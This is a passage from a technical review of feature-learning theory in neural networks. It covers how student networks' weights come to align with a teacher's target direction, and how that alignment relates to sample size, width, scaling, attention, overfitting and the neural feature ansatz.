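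- Keep all the input weights random and rely on the output weights. This costs d³, because the cubic part of a random student is spread over about d³ functions.
- Stretch the variance of all N neurons along u by a factor D. This costs ND for the input weights and (d/D)³ for the output weights, or (Nd)^(3/4) at the best D.
- Align M neurons strongly. Each costs about d, because a random vector in d dimensions rarely has a large component along u. These neurons then need output weights of about √N/M, which cost N/M in total.

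The last option therefore costs Md + N/M. This is smallest at

M ≈ √(N/d), with a total of about √(Nd).

With N = d = 1,000, the three required sample sizes are about a billion, 32,000 and 1,000. Widening the student to N = 100,000 raises the last to 10,000 and multiplies the number of aligned neurons by ten. This sample size grows like √N even though the teacher has not changed. Random weights require the fewest samples only when N exceeds d⁵.

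Rubin and colleagues tested this with ensembles of 300 trained networks. With N = d, the sample size at which A passed 0.1 grew in proportion to d. When they widened the student at d = 40 and n = 1,600, the number of aligned neurons grew in proportion to √(N/d). Learning has only begun when A is 0.1, since the error is still at least 81% of the teacher's variance according to the bound.

At mean-field scaling the output weights are effectively smaller, so their penalty is N²/M instead of N/M. The number of aligned neurons that minimizes the total penalty rises to N/√d, and the total rises to N√d. With N = d = 1,000, about 32 neurons align and the total penalty is about 32,000. Mean-field scaling therefore keeps an infinitely wide student aligned, but the student needs more data to align at the same noise level. If the noise level T also falls by a factor of N, the bound drops to about √d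 samples, too few to determine a direction with d coordinates. Rubin and colleagues note that overfitting can make their bound uninformative in this case.

### How alignment passes through three layers

With two hidden layers of N₁ and N₂ neurons, the student has more ways to represent the teacher. Suppose M₁ neurons in the first layer align with u, which adds a penalty of M₁d. Their activations turn u·x into nonlinear functions that contain the cubic part of the teacher. Each second-layer neuron then picks up a small cubic component of size √(β/N₂) and either sign. The weights between the layers add a penalty of N₁β/M₁, because they must draw on a few aligned neurons among many random ones. The output layer sums the small contributions, which adds a penalty of N₂/β. The three penalties are equal at the best values of M₁ and β.

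Alternatively, the whole first layer can stay random. A second-layer neuron can recover u·x by combining many first-layer neurons, each with a chance overlap of about 1/√d. This costs about d per second-layer neuron, just as it does to align a first-layer neuron directly. Rubin and colleagues obtain these totals for the cubic teacher:

| First layer | Second layer | Aligned neurons | Total cost |
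|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | None | d³ |
| Random | A few neurons learn u·x | √(N₂/d) in the second layer | √(N₂d) |
| A few neurons align with u | All neurons carry some of the cubic function | (N₁N₂/d²)^(1/3) in the first layer | (N₁N₂d)^(1/3) |

If both widths are proportional to d, the last two totals are of order d. The total for aligning the first layer grows with N₁, but the total for leaving it random does not. Up to constants, the first layer should align when N₁ is below √(N₂d). If N₁ is larger, the first-layer weights should stay random, and the direction should first appear in the second layer.

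To test the effect of sample size, Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 30 networks with N₁ = N₂ = d. The values of A for different dimensions fell on a single curve when plotted against n/d, and the transition became sharper as d grew. In another experiment, they widened only the first layer, with d = N₂ = 10 and n = 400, using ensembles of 300 networks. The number of aligned first-layer neurons initially grew as (N₁/d)^(1/3), as predicted. Then second-layer neurons began to learn u·x, and the first layer moved back towards its random distribution.

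This second experiment supports the predicted switch between layers, but ten dimensions are too few to test a high-dimensional limit. It also shows that measuring only the first layer's weights can miss a direction that a deeper layer has learned.

### Alignment in softmax attention

The same method applies to attention, in which a network compares the elements of a sequence and weights their contributions accordingly. The input is L tokens, each a list of d Gaussian numbers. The student has H attention heads, each with a d × d matrix for comparing tokens and a vector of output weights. The teacher sums products of the first coordinate of one token with the second and third coordinates of another.

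With random comparison matrices, the cost is Ld³. A head can lower this to √(HLd³) by developing a large matrix entry that links the first and second coordinates and a large output weight on the third. Alignment here means that the head has learned which pair of coordinates to compare, so it appears in one matrix entry instead of the angle between two vectors.

Even for a small model with L = 720, d = 8 and H = 2, the two predicted sample sizes are about 370,000 and 860, ignoring constant factors. Rubin and colleagues trained two-head students with d = 8 and 16, sequences of up to 720 tokens and between 350 and 1,000 samples. The measured A depended mainly on n/√(Ld³), which supports the smaller prediction. They did not vary the number of heads, so the predicted dependence on H remains untested.

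### How much do students learn when width is proportional to sample size?

Barbier and colleagues describe the usual view that, under standard scaling in this regime, feature learning is limited and the network behaves like a kernel method with the best regularisation. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) develop this view for deep networks in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*. In their approximate theory, a fully connected network with one output needs at most one adjustable number per hidden layer. With a single hidden layer, that number rescales the infinite-width kernel.

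The evidence comes from networks with 200 erf neurons per layer, trained on images of handwritten digits. The theory accounted for more than 99% of the variation in both training and test errors, but it became less accurate when depth and sample size were both large.

This cannot hold for every task, and the cubic teacher is a counterexample. The infinite-width kernel needs on the order of d³ samples to learn a cubic function, and multiplying the kernel by a constant does not change that. Yet the students of Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel with N = d began to learn one with a number of samples proportional to d. The two results may apply to different amounts of data, since the neurons align only above a particular value of n/d. The original kernel may also already do well on the digits, so that turning the student's neurons would improve its performance little.

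Part of the disagreement is over what counts as feature learning. Baglioni and colleagues distinguish the kernel that predicts the network's outputs from the empirical kernel, which measures how similarly the hidden neurons respond to different inputs. The two coincide only at infinite width with standard scaling. At finite width, a few numbers may describe the predictive kernel even if the empirical kernel has changed substantially, as in the linear student whose weights stretch along u.

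The disagreement extends to mean-field scaling, where the empirical kernels clearly depend on the data. Baglioni and colleagues nevertheless attribute the better predictions mainly to smaller random variation between trained networks, with little change in the average prediction. Under the scaling argument, however, about N/√d neurons should align strongly for a cubic teacher. Lower test error is consistent with both explanations, so distinguishing them requires measuring the average prediction and the weights.

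Baglioni and colleagues find that, for convolutional networks, even the rescaling approach changes the kernel separately for different local parts of the input, rather than by a single overall factor. This allows the network to adapt in more ways than a fully connected one.

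## Does more alignment always mean better predictions?

For a perceptron, a higher overlap always means fewer errors, because the error depends only on the overlap. In a two-layer student, a neuron with an overlap of 0.35 has only 12% of its squared length along the target direction. The other 88% is unrelated to the teacher but still affects the student's output.

### Spikes that carry no signal

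Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, split each weight vector into a part along the target direction u and a remainder perpendicular to it:

wᵢ = mᵢu + rᵢ.

Their student is the average of N neurons, f(x) = (1/N) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), with N proportional to d. Both layers train on one new sample at a time. If x⊥ is the part of the input perpendicular to u and e = y − f(x) is the error, one step changes the remainder by

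Δrᵢ = (η/N) e aᵢ σ′(wᵢ·x) x⊥.

The label depends only on u·x, so x⊥ carries no information about it. Although x⊥ points in a new random direction at every step, the factor in front of it is on average roughly aᵢ times a number common to all neurons, as in the single gradient step. The steps therefore add up to roughly aᵢp, where p is a sum of past inputs weighted by their errors. The remainders thus share the random direction p, which produces a spike.

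After δd samples, the shared part of each remainder has a length of order one, so the spike's eigenvalue is of order N. Demir and Doğan measured this eigenvalue in ReLU students with d = N = 1000, a tanh teacher and δ = 2. Over five runs, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between remainders was 63.3 ± 1.6, and the initial bulk ended at 4. Halving the network's size roughly halved the eigenvalue, as expected.

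The spike made up only 5.5% of the remainders' mean squared length, but it was 40 ± 3% as large as the mean squared component along u. These figures imply a typical overlap of about 0.35. The formula for a single gradient step gives a similar ratio of random to aligned squared length, μ̄²/(δμ₁*²), which is 0.54 for a tanh teacher at δ = 2. The comparison is rough because the errors change as the student learns.

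For bounded activations with three bounded derivatives, Demir and Doğan prove that the noise entering the remainders has an isotropic part and a coherent part that depends on the teacher. They do not derive the positions of the spikes. The eigenvalues were measured in simulations with ReLU, which the proofs do not cover because it is neither bounded nor smooth.

### Why a shared remainder raises the error

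The teacher gives the same label to all inputs with the same value of u·x, but the student's outputs for them differ because x⊥ differs. If the remainders are perpendicular to one another, each neuron receives independent noise, and averaging over N neurons reduces the variance to order 1/N. If the remainders share the direction p, every neuron receives the same noise p·x, scaled by aᵢ. The output layer multiplies by aᵢ again, so for an increasing activation the contributions all have the same sign and do not cancel, however wide the student is.

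Demir and Doğan approximate the remainders by a bulk plus spikes, and split the resulting error into three terms:

- the squared difference between the teacher and the student's average output at each value of u·x
- the variance from the bulk
- the variance from the spikes

The last term is never negative. It vanishes only if the spikes have no net effect on the output.

One experiment tested whether training the remainders does harm by comparing full training with a version that fixed each remainder's direction at its random starting value. Each neuron could still change its component along u and the length of its remainder. With d = N = 300, a ReLU student, a tanh teacher and 20 samples per input dimension, the frozen version had the lower test error. The components along u grew at a similar rate in both, so the frozen version did not learn the teacher's direction faster.

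This experiment does not isolate the effect of the spikes, because freezing also stopped the remainders from growing longer, which by itself reduces noise and slightly raises the overlaps. It is also not a practical training method, because it requires knowing u. But it shows how little of the first layer this task needs. Demir and Doğan then fixed the remainders' lengths and made each mᵢ proportional to aᵢ, which cut the trainable parameters from 90,300 to 301 and hardly changed the test error.

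### Aligning with a noisy average

Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, report that image classifiers can learn features too strongly. They multiplied each network's output by a constant c and divided the learning rate by c. A smaller c strengthens feature learning, for the same reason that mean-field scaling does. They trained standard image networks (VGG19 and three sizes of ResNet) on the photo collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and compared only settings in which the networks reached at least 99% training accuracy.

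An intermediate value of c worked best in every network. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, test accuracy peaked at 59.76% with c = 1/16, compared with 53.57% at the default c = 1, and fell when c was smaller than 1/16. On artificial dog images, the choice of c mattered more when the images varied in more independent ways.

Yeom and colleagues explain the decline with a two-layer ReLU network that separates two classes. Each input is ys plus Gaussian noise, where y = ±1 is its label and the unit vector s is the signal direction. They vary the strength of feature learning by changing the size of the initial weights, which has the same effect as varying c. With small initial weights, the neurons turn before the loss falls, as in silent alignment. They turn towards the mean of the training inputs in their class, and they get closer to it when the initial weights are smaller.

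The mean of a finite sample is not exactly s. With noise of standard deviation ν in each coordinate and n₊ inputs in the class, the angle φ between them satisfies

tan²φ ≈ ν²d/n₊.

A student that follows the sample mean very closely therefore stays at this angle to the signal. Yeom and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy over-alignment. With larger initial weights, the student can end up closer to s or further from it, and they call the second case over-fitting. They prove an upper bound on the error with one term for each effect, and their simulations of the model show the same trade-off.

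Over-alignment hurts predictions because the weights closely match a noisy estimate of the true direction s. In this model, more overlap with s itself always lowers a linear predictor's error rate, which is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds R/ν, where R is the predictor's overlap with s.

The explanation applies only under narrow conditions. The theory requires every pair of training inputs from the same class to have a positive inner product, so the noise must be low. In the high-dimensional limit, Yeom and colleagues find that the trade-off remains only if the dimension d grows like n² log n, where n is the number of samples. For 100 samples, that is about 46,000 dimensions. When n grows in proportion to d, the sample mean converges to the signal direction and the smallest initial weights are best.

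The error rates in the model are also tiny. For example, with ν = 0.1, d = 1000 and ten samples in the class, the sample mean is 45 degrees away from s, yet a student that follows it misclassifies fewer than one in a trillion new inputs. So although the model can explain why an intermediate strength is best, it can't explain a gap of six percentage points on photographs.

Experiments with five-layer convolutional networks provide some indirect support. The best c fell as the width and the training set grew, close to the predicted 1/(n²N). This fits the explanation, since more data bring the sample mean closer to the signal. But photographs have no known signal direction, so the experiments cannot show that over-alignment caused the drop in accuracy.

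### Learning early, overfitting late

Alignment can also disappear if training continues for too long. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, follow a student from its first alignment until it fits noisy labels perfectly. The student is again an average of N neurons, with weight vectors of length one. All its output weights start at the same constant, and both layers train on a fixed dataset. The number of samples per weight, n/(Nd), stays fixed as N grows. For a teacher with a single target direction and a linear part, they find three stages:

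1. At times of order one, the neurons align with the teacher, and the training and test errors fall together.
2. Between times of order one and order N, the output weights grow slowly. The test error stays roughly constant.
3. At times of order N, the output weights reach order √N and the training error falls to zero. The overlap drops to order 1/√N and the test error rises.

Overfitting comes late because the student needs large output weights to fit noise. With output weights of size a, a student that averages N neurons can match random labels only to order a√(d/n), which is of order a/√N when n/(Nd) is fixed. The output weights must therefore grow from order one to order √N, which takes longer in wider students.

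Montanari and Urbani prove that, for bounded activations, the gap between test and training error is at most a constant times (1 + t)²/√N, so it stays small until at least a time of order N^(1/4). The estimate of order N comes from dynamical mean-field theory, applied to a model that replaces the student's outputs with Gaussian ones of the same covariance. For N = 10,000, the two times are of order 10 and 10,000. The proof therefore confirms that overfitting is delayed, but not that the delay is of order N. In simulations of real networks with d = 200, the errors followed the predicted curves closely.

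One example shows how much stopping early can reduce prediction error. The teacher and the student's neurons use the same function, whose linear part has variance 0.9 and cubic part has variance 0.17. The label noise has variance 0.09. At the end of the first stage, the overlap approaches 1 and the mean squared error on new labels approaches 0.09, the noise variance. If training continues until the student fits every label, an approximate formula gives an error between 0.26 and 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best linear predictor.

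The best time to stop is therefore after the first stage, well before the training error reaches zero. At fixed n/(Nd), a wider student has a longer period in which to stop. Nguyen and Barbier saw overfitting in students much wider than the effective width, but they held the amount of data fixed, so the two results are consistent. The result also depends on small initial output weights, because a student whose output weights start at order √N skips some or all of the alignment.

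At the end of training, the overlap is close to zero, but the student can still reproduce the teacher's linear part because an overlap of order 1/√N multiplied by an output weight of order √N gives a contribution of order one. The output alignment from the previous section, which measures how much of the teacher's function the output contains, is still about 0.84.

### When predictions improve as alignment is lost

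In that example, overlap and accuracy decline together. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, found that the overlap can also vanish while the test error keeps falling. Their student trains on a fresh batch at every step, so it cannot overfit a fixed dataset. For a very wide student whose neurons all have overlap R and output weight a, the error is

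(α₁ − aβ₁R)² + (α₂ − aβ₂R²)² + (α₃ − aβ₃R³)² + …,

where αⱼ and βⱼ are the Hermite coefficients of the teacher and the activation. Training follows the slope of this expression. The overlap changes quickly and settles near the value that suits the current output weight. Then both drift slowly together.

Take the activation z + (z² − 1)/√2 and the teacher z − (z² − 1)/√2, which differ only in the sign of the quadratic part. Starting from a positive output weight, the overlap first rises. Its slow drift then passes through these values:

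| Overlap R | Output weight a | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 1.21 |
| 0.01 | 98 | 1.02 |

The student's quadratic part has the wrong sign, so any positive overlap R adds to the error. Training lowers R and raises the output weight a, which preserves the linear part, which depends on aR, and shrinks the quadratic part, which depends on aR². The error tends to 1, the error of the best linear predictor. A perfect student exists at a = R = −1, but training cannot reach it from a positive output weight.

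Imai and colleagues prove that this happens when the student's low-degree nonlinear terms are missing from the teacher or have the opposite sign, provided the output weights start large enough. In the example, the overlap eventually falls as the inverse cube root of time. The theorem describes an idealised limit in which the output weights change infinitely slowly compared with the overlap. They support this separation with numerical solutions. They also trained real networks with d = 10,000 and N = 500 or 1,000 for up to 10,000 steps, using 10,000 new samples per step. In these networks, the overlap decayed gradually while the output weights grew.

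### What else determines the error

For Gaussian inputs and neurons of length one, the formula of Montanari and Urbani gives the exact error of any two-layer student. Apart from label noise, the mean squared error is

E[g²] − (2/N) Σᵢ aᵢG(Rᵢ) + (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼH(Qᵢⱼ).

Here g is the teacher's link function and Qᵢⱼ is the overlap between student neurons i and j. G(R) is the average product of the teacher's output and the output of a student neuron whose overlap with the teacher is R. H(Q) is the same average for two student neurons with overlap Q. The formula therefore depends on the numbers aᵢ, Rᵢ and Qᵢⱼ, the functions σ and g, and the neurons' lengths if these differ. The remainders enter only through their inner products, so their individual directions do not matter.

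For example, suppose that the teacher is y = u·x and the student has 100 linear neurons, all with overlap R and output weight a. If the remainders of any two neurons have cosine c, the error is

(1 − aR)² + a²(1 − R²)(c + (1 − c)/100).

Two students with R = 0.6 and a = 1/0.6 both reproduce the teacher correctly on average. In the first, the remainders are perpendicular to one another (c = 0), and the error is 0.018. In the second, the remainders have a cosine of 0.1 with one another, and the error is 0.19, about eleven times as large. Both students have an output alignment of 1, which gives the same lower bound on the error, zero.

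The error also depends on the output weights. If the first student has a = 1 instead, its error rises to 0.17. A student with higher overlap can still have a larger error if its remainders are correlated. With R = 0.8, a = 1/0.8 and c = 0.1, the error is 0.061, more than three times the first student's original error, although the first student's overlap is only 0.6.

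## Do the predictions hold outside the idealised models?

Most of the formulas so far assume Gaussian inputs with no preferred direction and a teacher whose directions are known. Many also keep the output weights fixed during training. Networks trained on real data break all three assumptions. The evidence that the predictions still hold for these networks is strongest when a formula gives the measured value. It is weaker when a measured quantity only rises, falls or scales as the theory predicts. It is weakest when a trained network shows a pattern like the one in the theory, but nobody has calculated what the pattern should be for that network and its data.

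### Inputs with a strong direction of their own

Real inputs usually vary much more along some directions than along others. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*, study Gaussian inputs with variance 1 along one direction θ and 1/(1 + κ) along every direction orthogonal to θ. The teacher has a single target direction u and information exponent s.

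A ReLU neuron whose weight vector is kept at length one can fail to learn the target direction even when θ = u, where the inputs alone reveal that direction. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that if s is at least 3 and κ lies between a constant and d^((s−2)/(s−1)), then with high probability over the random start, the overlap R never rises above order 1/√d, even with unlimited data.

The cause is the neuron's mean squared output, which is part of the squared error. For isotropic inputs it is the same in every direction, but here it is (1 + κR²)/(2(1 + κ)), so turning away from u lowers it. Once κ is above about 1, this effect decreases R at a rate of order R, while matching the labels increases R at a rate of order κ^((s−1)/2)R^(s−1). At R = 1/√d, the increase is faster than the decrease only if κ exceeds d^((s−2)/(s−1)), the threshold in the theorem. For s = 3 and d = 10,000, this threshold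 is about 100.

Dividing the neuron's input by its standard deviation, much as batch normalisation does in practice, removes the push. Learning then depends on the correlation R̄ between the student's input w·x and the teacher's input u·x. For isotropic inputs R̄ is just the overlap. For a unit vector w and the inputs here,

R̄ = [w·u + κ(w·θ)(u·θ)] / √((1 + κ(w·θ)²)(1 + κ(u·θ)²)).

At a random start, w·u and w·θ are both about 1/√d. For κ up to d, this gives three regimes:

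- If κ is below 1/(u·θ), R̄ starts at about 1/√d, and the strong direction does not help.
- If κ is between 1/(u·θ) and 1/(u·θ)², R̄ starts at about κ(u·θ)/√d.
- If κ is above 1/(u·θ)², R̄ starts at about √(κ/d), whatever the angle between u and θ.

About d/R̄^(2(s−1)) samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if training also preconditions the gradient (multiplies it by the inverse of the input covariance). Without preconditioning, the bound is larger by a factor of about κ². The table shows both bounds, without constants, for s = 3, d = 10,000 and u·θ = 0.1.

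| κ | Starting R̄ | Sufficient n with preconditioning | Sufficient n without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10¹² | 9 × 10¹² |
| 30 | 0.03 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 10⁶ | 10¹² |

These are upper bounds, and the one for isotropic inputs is loose because online training needs only about d² samples for s = 3, or 10⁸. Only the preconditioned bound at κ = 1,000 is below 10⁸. The theorems show how the number of samples required scales with d, but they do not give an alignment coefficient.

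With structured inputs, good predictions also no longer require a large overlap. At κ = 1,000 and u·θ = 0.1, a student with w = θ has R̄ = 0.95 but an overlap of only 0.1 with u. The inputs vary so much along θ that the small component of u along θ accounts for most of the variation in the teacher's input. A student can also start at θ, which can be estimated from unlabelled data. With preconditioning, it then needs a number of samples roughly proportional to d whenever κ is above 1/(u·θ)². For the case θ = u, the same group proved in companion work that a number of samples proportional to d can be enough for both two-layer networks and kernel regression.

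### Comparing students when the teacher is unknown

Without a known teacher, one can still compare two students. Suppose that their learned unit vectors have the same overlap R with an unknown direction u, and call the remainders r and r′:

w = Ru + √(1 − R²) r and w′ = Ru + √(1 − R²) r′,

w·w′ = R² + (1 − R²) r·r′,

w·w′ ≈ R² if the remainders are uncorrelated.

*Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to detect alignment without a teacher. For example, a mutual overlap of 0.64 implies that each student has an overlap of 0.8 with u. If the remainders are independent random directions, their inner product is only about 1/√d.

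Two students trained on the same data have correlated remainders even if their initial weights differ. After one gradient step, each student's leading singular vector combines v, the average of yx, with a random direction from its initial weights. The students share v, including its sampling noise, so their mutual overlap equals the spectral factor alone. With independent data, it equals the product of the spectral and sampling factors, and this product is each student's squared overlap with u. In the earlier example with δ = 4 and ψ = 2, the mutual overlap is 0.77 with shared data and 0.61 with independent data. Mutual overlap therefore overestimates alignment with the teacher when students share data.

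### How noise and sample size affect agreement

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of two-layer linear students on independent data from the same noisy linear teacher. Both layers were trained. Let SNR be the variance of the teacher's output divided by the variance of the label noise. In the limit, the mutual overlap of the learned directions is

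SNR / (SNR + 1/(δ − 1)) for δ > 1,

δ × SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − δ)) for δ < 1.

This is exactly the squared overlap of either student with the teacher. For δ > 1, for example, each student learns the teacher's weights plus noise, and the ratio of the noise's squared length to that of the teacher's weights is 1/(SNR × (δ − 1)). Umar and Laio derive the formula assuming that the input covariance matrices of the two datasets have the same eigenvectors, which is not true of independent samples. The relation above gives the same result without this assumption, because with Gaussian inputs the remainders point in independent random directions.

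| SNR | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 1 | δ = 1.1 | δ = 2 | δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Reducing the noise always increases agreement, but adding data can decrease it. At δ = 1, the student has just enough free parameters to fit every noisy label, and fitting them all amplifies the noise without limit.

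To compare two students' hidden layers, Umar and Laio measure how well the nearest neighbours of an input in one student's representation predict its neighbours in the other's. For linear students, this measure depends only on the mutual overlap. It matched the formula for this dependence in simulations with d = 200, 100 hidden neurons and both layers trained.

Results for ReLU students and image classifiers match the predictions only in trend. With 20 ReLU neurons and the same linear teacher, agreement increased with the SNR and was lowest when n was close to the number of first-layer weights, though it did not fall to zero. Umar and Laio also trained pairs of convolutional networks on non-overlapping parts of CIFAR-10, with some labels replaced by random ones. Agreement fell as label noise increased and again had a minimum near the point where the networks could just fit their training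 labels. Each pair started from the same initial weights, which could add some agreement unrelated to the task. The neighbour measure also can't be converted into an overlap with a target direction in these networks.

Umar and Laio conclude that agreement does not track prediction error. For linear students with δ > 1, whether this holds depends on how the error is measured. At a fixed noise level, the error beyond the label noise is the same for weak and strong teachers. But dividing that error by the variance of the teacher's output gives a relative error e, and the mutual overlap is exactly 1/(1 + e). Their comparison of architectures supports the conclusion better, because neighbours in a ReLU student's representation predicted neighbours in a linear student's better than the reverse, even though the ReLU student usually had the higher test error.

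### Spikes during training, and a test on faces

Park and colleagues follow the BBP transition through training in a linear network with N outputs and a teacher matrix of rank one. With unlimited data, each step multiplies the initial weights by 1 − η and moves the student towards the teacher. After t steps, the student's weights are therefore (1 − η)^t times their initial values plus 1 − (1 − η)^t times the teacher's. If σ₀ is the scale of the initial weights, a spike leaves the bulk at

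t = ln(1 + ψ^(1/4)σ₀) / (−ln(1 − η)).

For ψ = 0.5 and σ₀ = 1, this takes about 6 steps at η = 0.1 and 61 steps at η = 0.01. A spike eventually appears for any η between 0 and 1, because the random weights keep shrinking. With N = 100, the simulated squared overlap after one step matched the formula, and the mutual overlap behaved the same way. Both overlaps compare patterns across the network's outputs, not directions in input space.

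They then trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to predict people's ages from the UTKFace photographs, varying the learning rate and the size of the initial weights. To compare networks with different initial weights, they measured the overlap between the spaces spanned by the leading k input singular vectors. By chance, this overlap would be k/d. Test error was low only in a middle range of settings, where the overlap was well above chance for many values of k. At small learning rates with large initial weights, the overlap stayed at chance.

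When the learning rate was too large, the networks also shared leading directions, but these were principal components of the photographs, the directions along which the images vary most. Park and colleagues attribute this to the gradient. If the errors fluctuate so strongly that they carry no information about age, each weight change is a sum of images multiplied by random numbers, so it varies most along the same directions as the images. This is another case of correlated remainders, since the students share directions without having learned the task. In the well-trained networks, the leading directions overlapped little with the principal components, so this explanation is less likely to account for their similarity.

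In the face experiment, the ranges of good and bad settings look like those of the linear model, but their boundaries come from measured test errors, not from a calculation for this network and dataset.

### The neural feature ansatz

A trained network's gradients offer another way to study alignment without a teacher. For a single-index teacher g(u·x), the gradient with respect to the input is g′(u·x)u, which always lies along u. The average of the gradient times its own transpose is therefore a multiple of uuᵀ. For a student f, the corresponding matrix is

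G = average over the samples of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ.

Its leading eigenvectors are the input directions to which the output is most sensitive. If the student has learned the teacher's function well, including its slopes, these eigenvectors are close to the target directions.

The neural feature ansatz, proposed by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, states that after training, WᵀW is nearly proportional to G or to a power of G, where W is the weight matrix with one row per neuron. WᵀW is therefore the sum of wᵢwᵢᵀ over all neurons. Similar relations apply to deeper layers. The usual measure of agreement is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, flattened into vectors.

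Some similarity between G and WᵀW is automatic, because the gradient passes through the weights. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) show in *Feature learning as alignment* that G = WᵀKW, where K is the average outer product of the output's gradients with respect to the neurons' inputs. If K were the identity, G would equal WᵀW. In their test with Gaussian inputs and the teacher x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁, the similarity after training was 0.93. It fell to 0.53 when they replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, so training had produced more agreement than the form of G alone would give.

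Their explanation starts from the change in the weights, W̄ = W − W₀. Let Y be the diagonal matrix of labels, and let B be the n × n matrix of inner products between the gradients that make up K, one for each pair of samples. If the initial outputs are zero, then at the start of training

W̄ᵀW̄ grows in proportion to XᵀYBYX, and W̄ᵀKW̄ in proportion to XᵀYB²YX.

The two expressions differ only by one power of B. Beaglehole and colleagues prove that their similarity tends to 1 when the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere, the teacher has a linear part, the student is infinitely wide and n is somewhat larger than d. In this limit, the largest part of B is a matrix whose entries are all equal, so both expressions become multiples of vvᵀ, where v is again the average of yx.

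They also calculated the similarity in the proportional limit for a quadratic student. They tested the result at n = d = N = 1,024 on artificial data designed to make the two expressions disagree, and the predicted and measured values were close. This agreement covers only the start of training.

For networks trained on real data, the evidence shows only that matrices computed from the weights and from the gradients are similar. Beaglehole and colleagues describe high correlations between the two in image networks and GPT-family language models. In their own tests on six image datasets and a small language model, the weight changes agreed with the gradients more closely than the full weights did. But no target direction is known in these cases, so the agreement does not show that either matrix aligns with one.

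### Where the ansatz fails

The ansatz can fail when the initial weights are large. In the lazy regime, WᵀW stays close to its random starting value, while G reflects only a little of the task. Beaglehole and colleagues held the size of each layer's update constant and made it much larger in the first layer. The similarity between WᵀW and G then approached 1 at every initial scale they tried, and both matrices moved closer to the teacher's gradient matrix.

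The right power of G depends on depth. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that, for L linear layers, W₁ᵀW₁ = G^(1/L) throughout training if adjacent layers start balanced, meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ and so on. For two layers this takes one line:

G = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

If the layers are not balanced, weight decay eventually makes the relation hold. In an example with five linear layers, the similarity was already 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000 afterwards, so a value above 0.9 is not by itself evidence of learning.

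The ansatz can also fail when the student is well aligned with the teacher. Tansley and colleagues consider a teacher max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) and a student with the same two neurons, so every matched overlap is 1. WᵀW is then the identity, but G has eigenvalues 3/4 and 1/4 when the four sign combinations of the inputs are equally likely. No nonzero power of G is proportional to the identity, so the ansatz fails, although the similarity between WᵀW and G is still 0.89.

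In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) construct a much larger failure. The labels are 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, only the first two coordinates have a non-zero gradient, so they dominate G. The weights must also represent x₃x₄, whose coefficient is fifty times as large, so the last two coordinates dominate WᵀW. In a trained quadratic network, the similarity was below 0.07.

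Boix-Adsera and colleagues propose an alternative that follows directly from weight decay. When training has converged, the gradient of the loss cancels the weight-decay term λW. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of (gradient of the sample's loss with respect to x) xᵀ.

In the constructed example, the two sides of the relation had a similarity of 0.994. In five-layer networks trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, the relation generally held more closely at convergence than the ansatz did. But it describes most of training poorly, and at convergence it holds whether or not the student has learned the teacher's directions.

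The gradient directions are also useful for prediction on real data. Recursive feature machines are kernel methods that repeatedly calculate G and stretch the inputs along its leading directions. Boix-Adsera and colleagues report an average accuracy across 120 tabular datasets of 85.1% for this method, 85.2% when their relation replaces G, and 83.7% for the same kernel without feature learning. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies the method for mathematical tasks with corrupted data. These results show that learned directions can improve predictions, but they do not show that neural networks learn the same directions.

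### Do learned directions transfer to new classes?

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, extend the one-gradient-step theory to classification. Their inputs need not be Gaussian or centred on zero, so each class can have its own mean. The student learns to separate every pair of classes, with separate output weights for each pair. After one step at a constant learning rate, the change in the first layer is close to a sum of rank-one matrices, one per pair. The input direction for classes i and j is

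βᵢⱼ = (sum of inputs in class i − sum of inputs in class j)/n.

With equal class sizes, this is proportional to the difference between the two class means. The directions for K classes together span at most K − 1 dimensions.

The same directions determine what the step contributes to the representation of a new class. With two training classes there is a single direction β, and for a new class with mean μ the theory depends on β·μ. In numerical evaluations of the theory's formulas, the average inner product between representations of the same class increased with |β·μ|. The inner products are not normalised, so part of this increase comes from representations having larger norms rather than forming tighter clusters. In the same evaluations, two new classes became easier to separate if their values of β·μ had opposite signs and harder if they had the same sign.

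Yoo and colleagues tested the role of β with n = d = N = 2,048. They trained networks on classes whose β either distinguished two test inputs or was perpendicular to both. Training on the distinguishing directions separated the two inputs' representations more, while training on the perpendicular direction added little separation. The approximate formula and the actual network showed the same trend.

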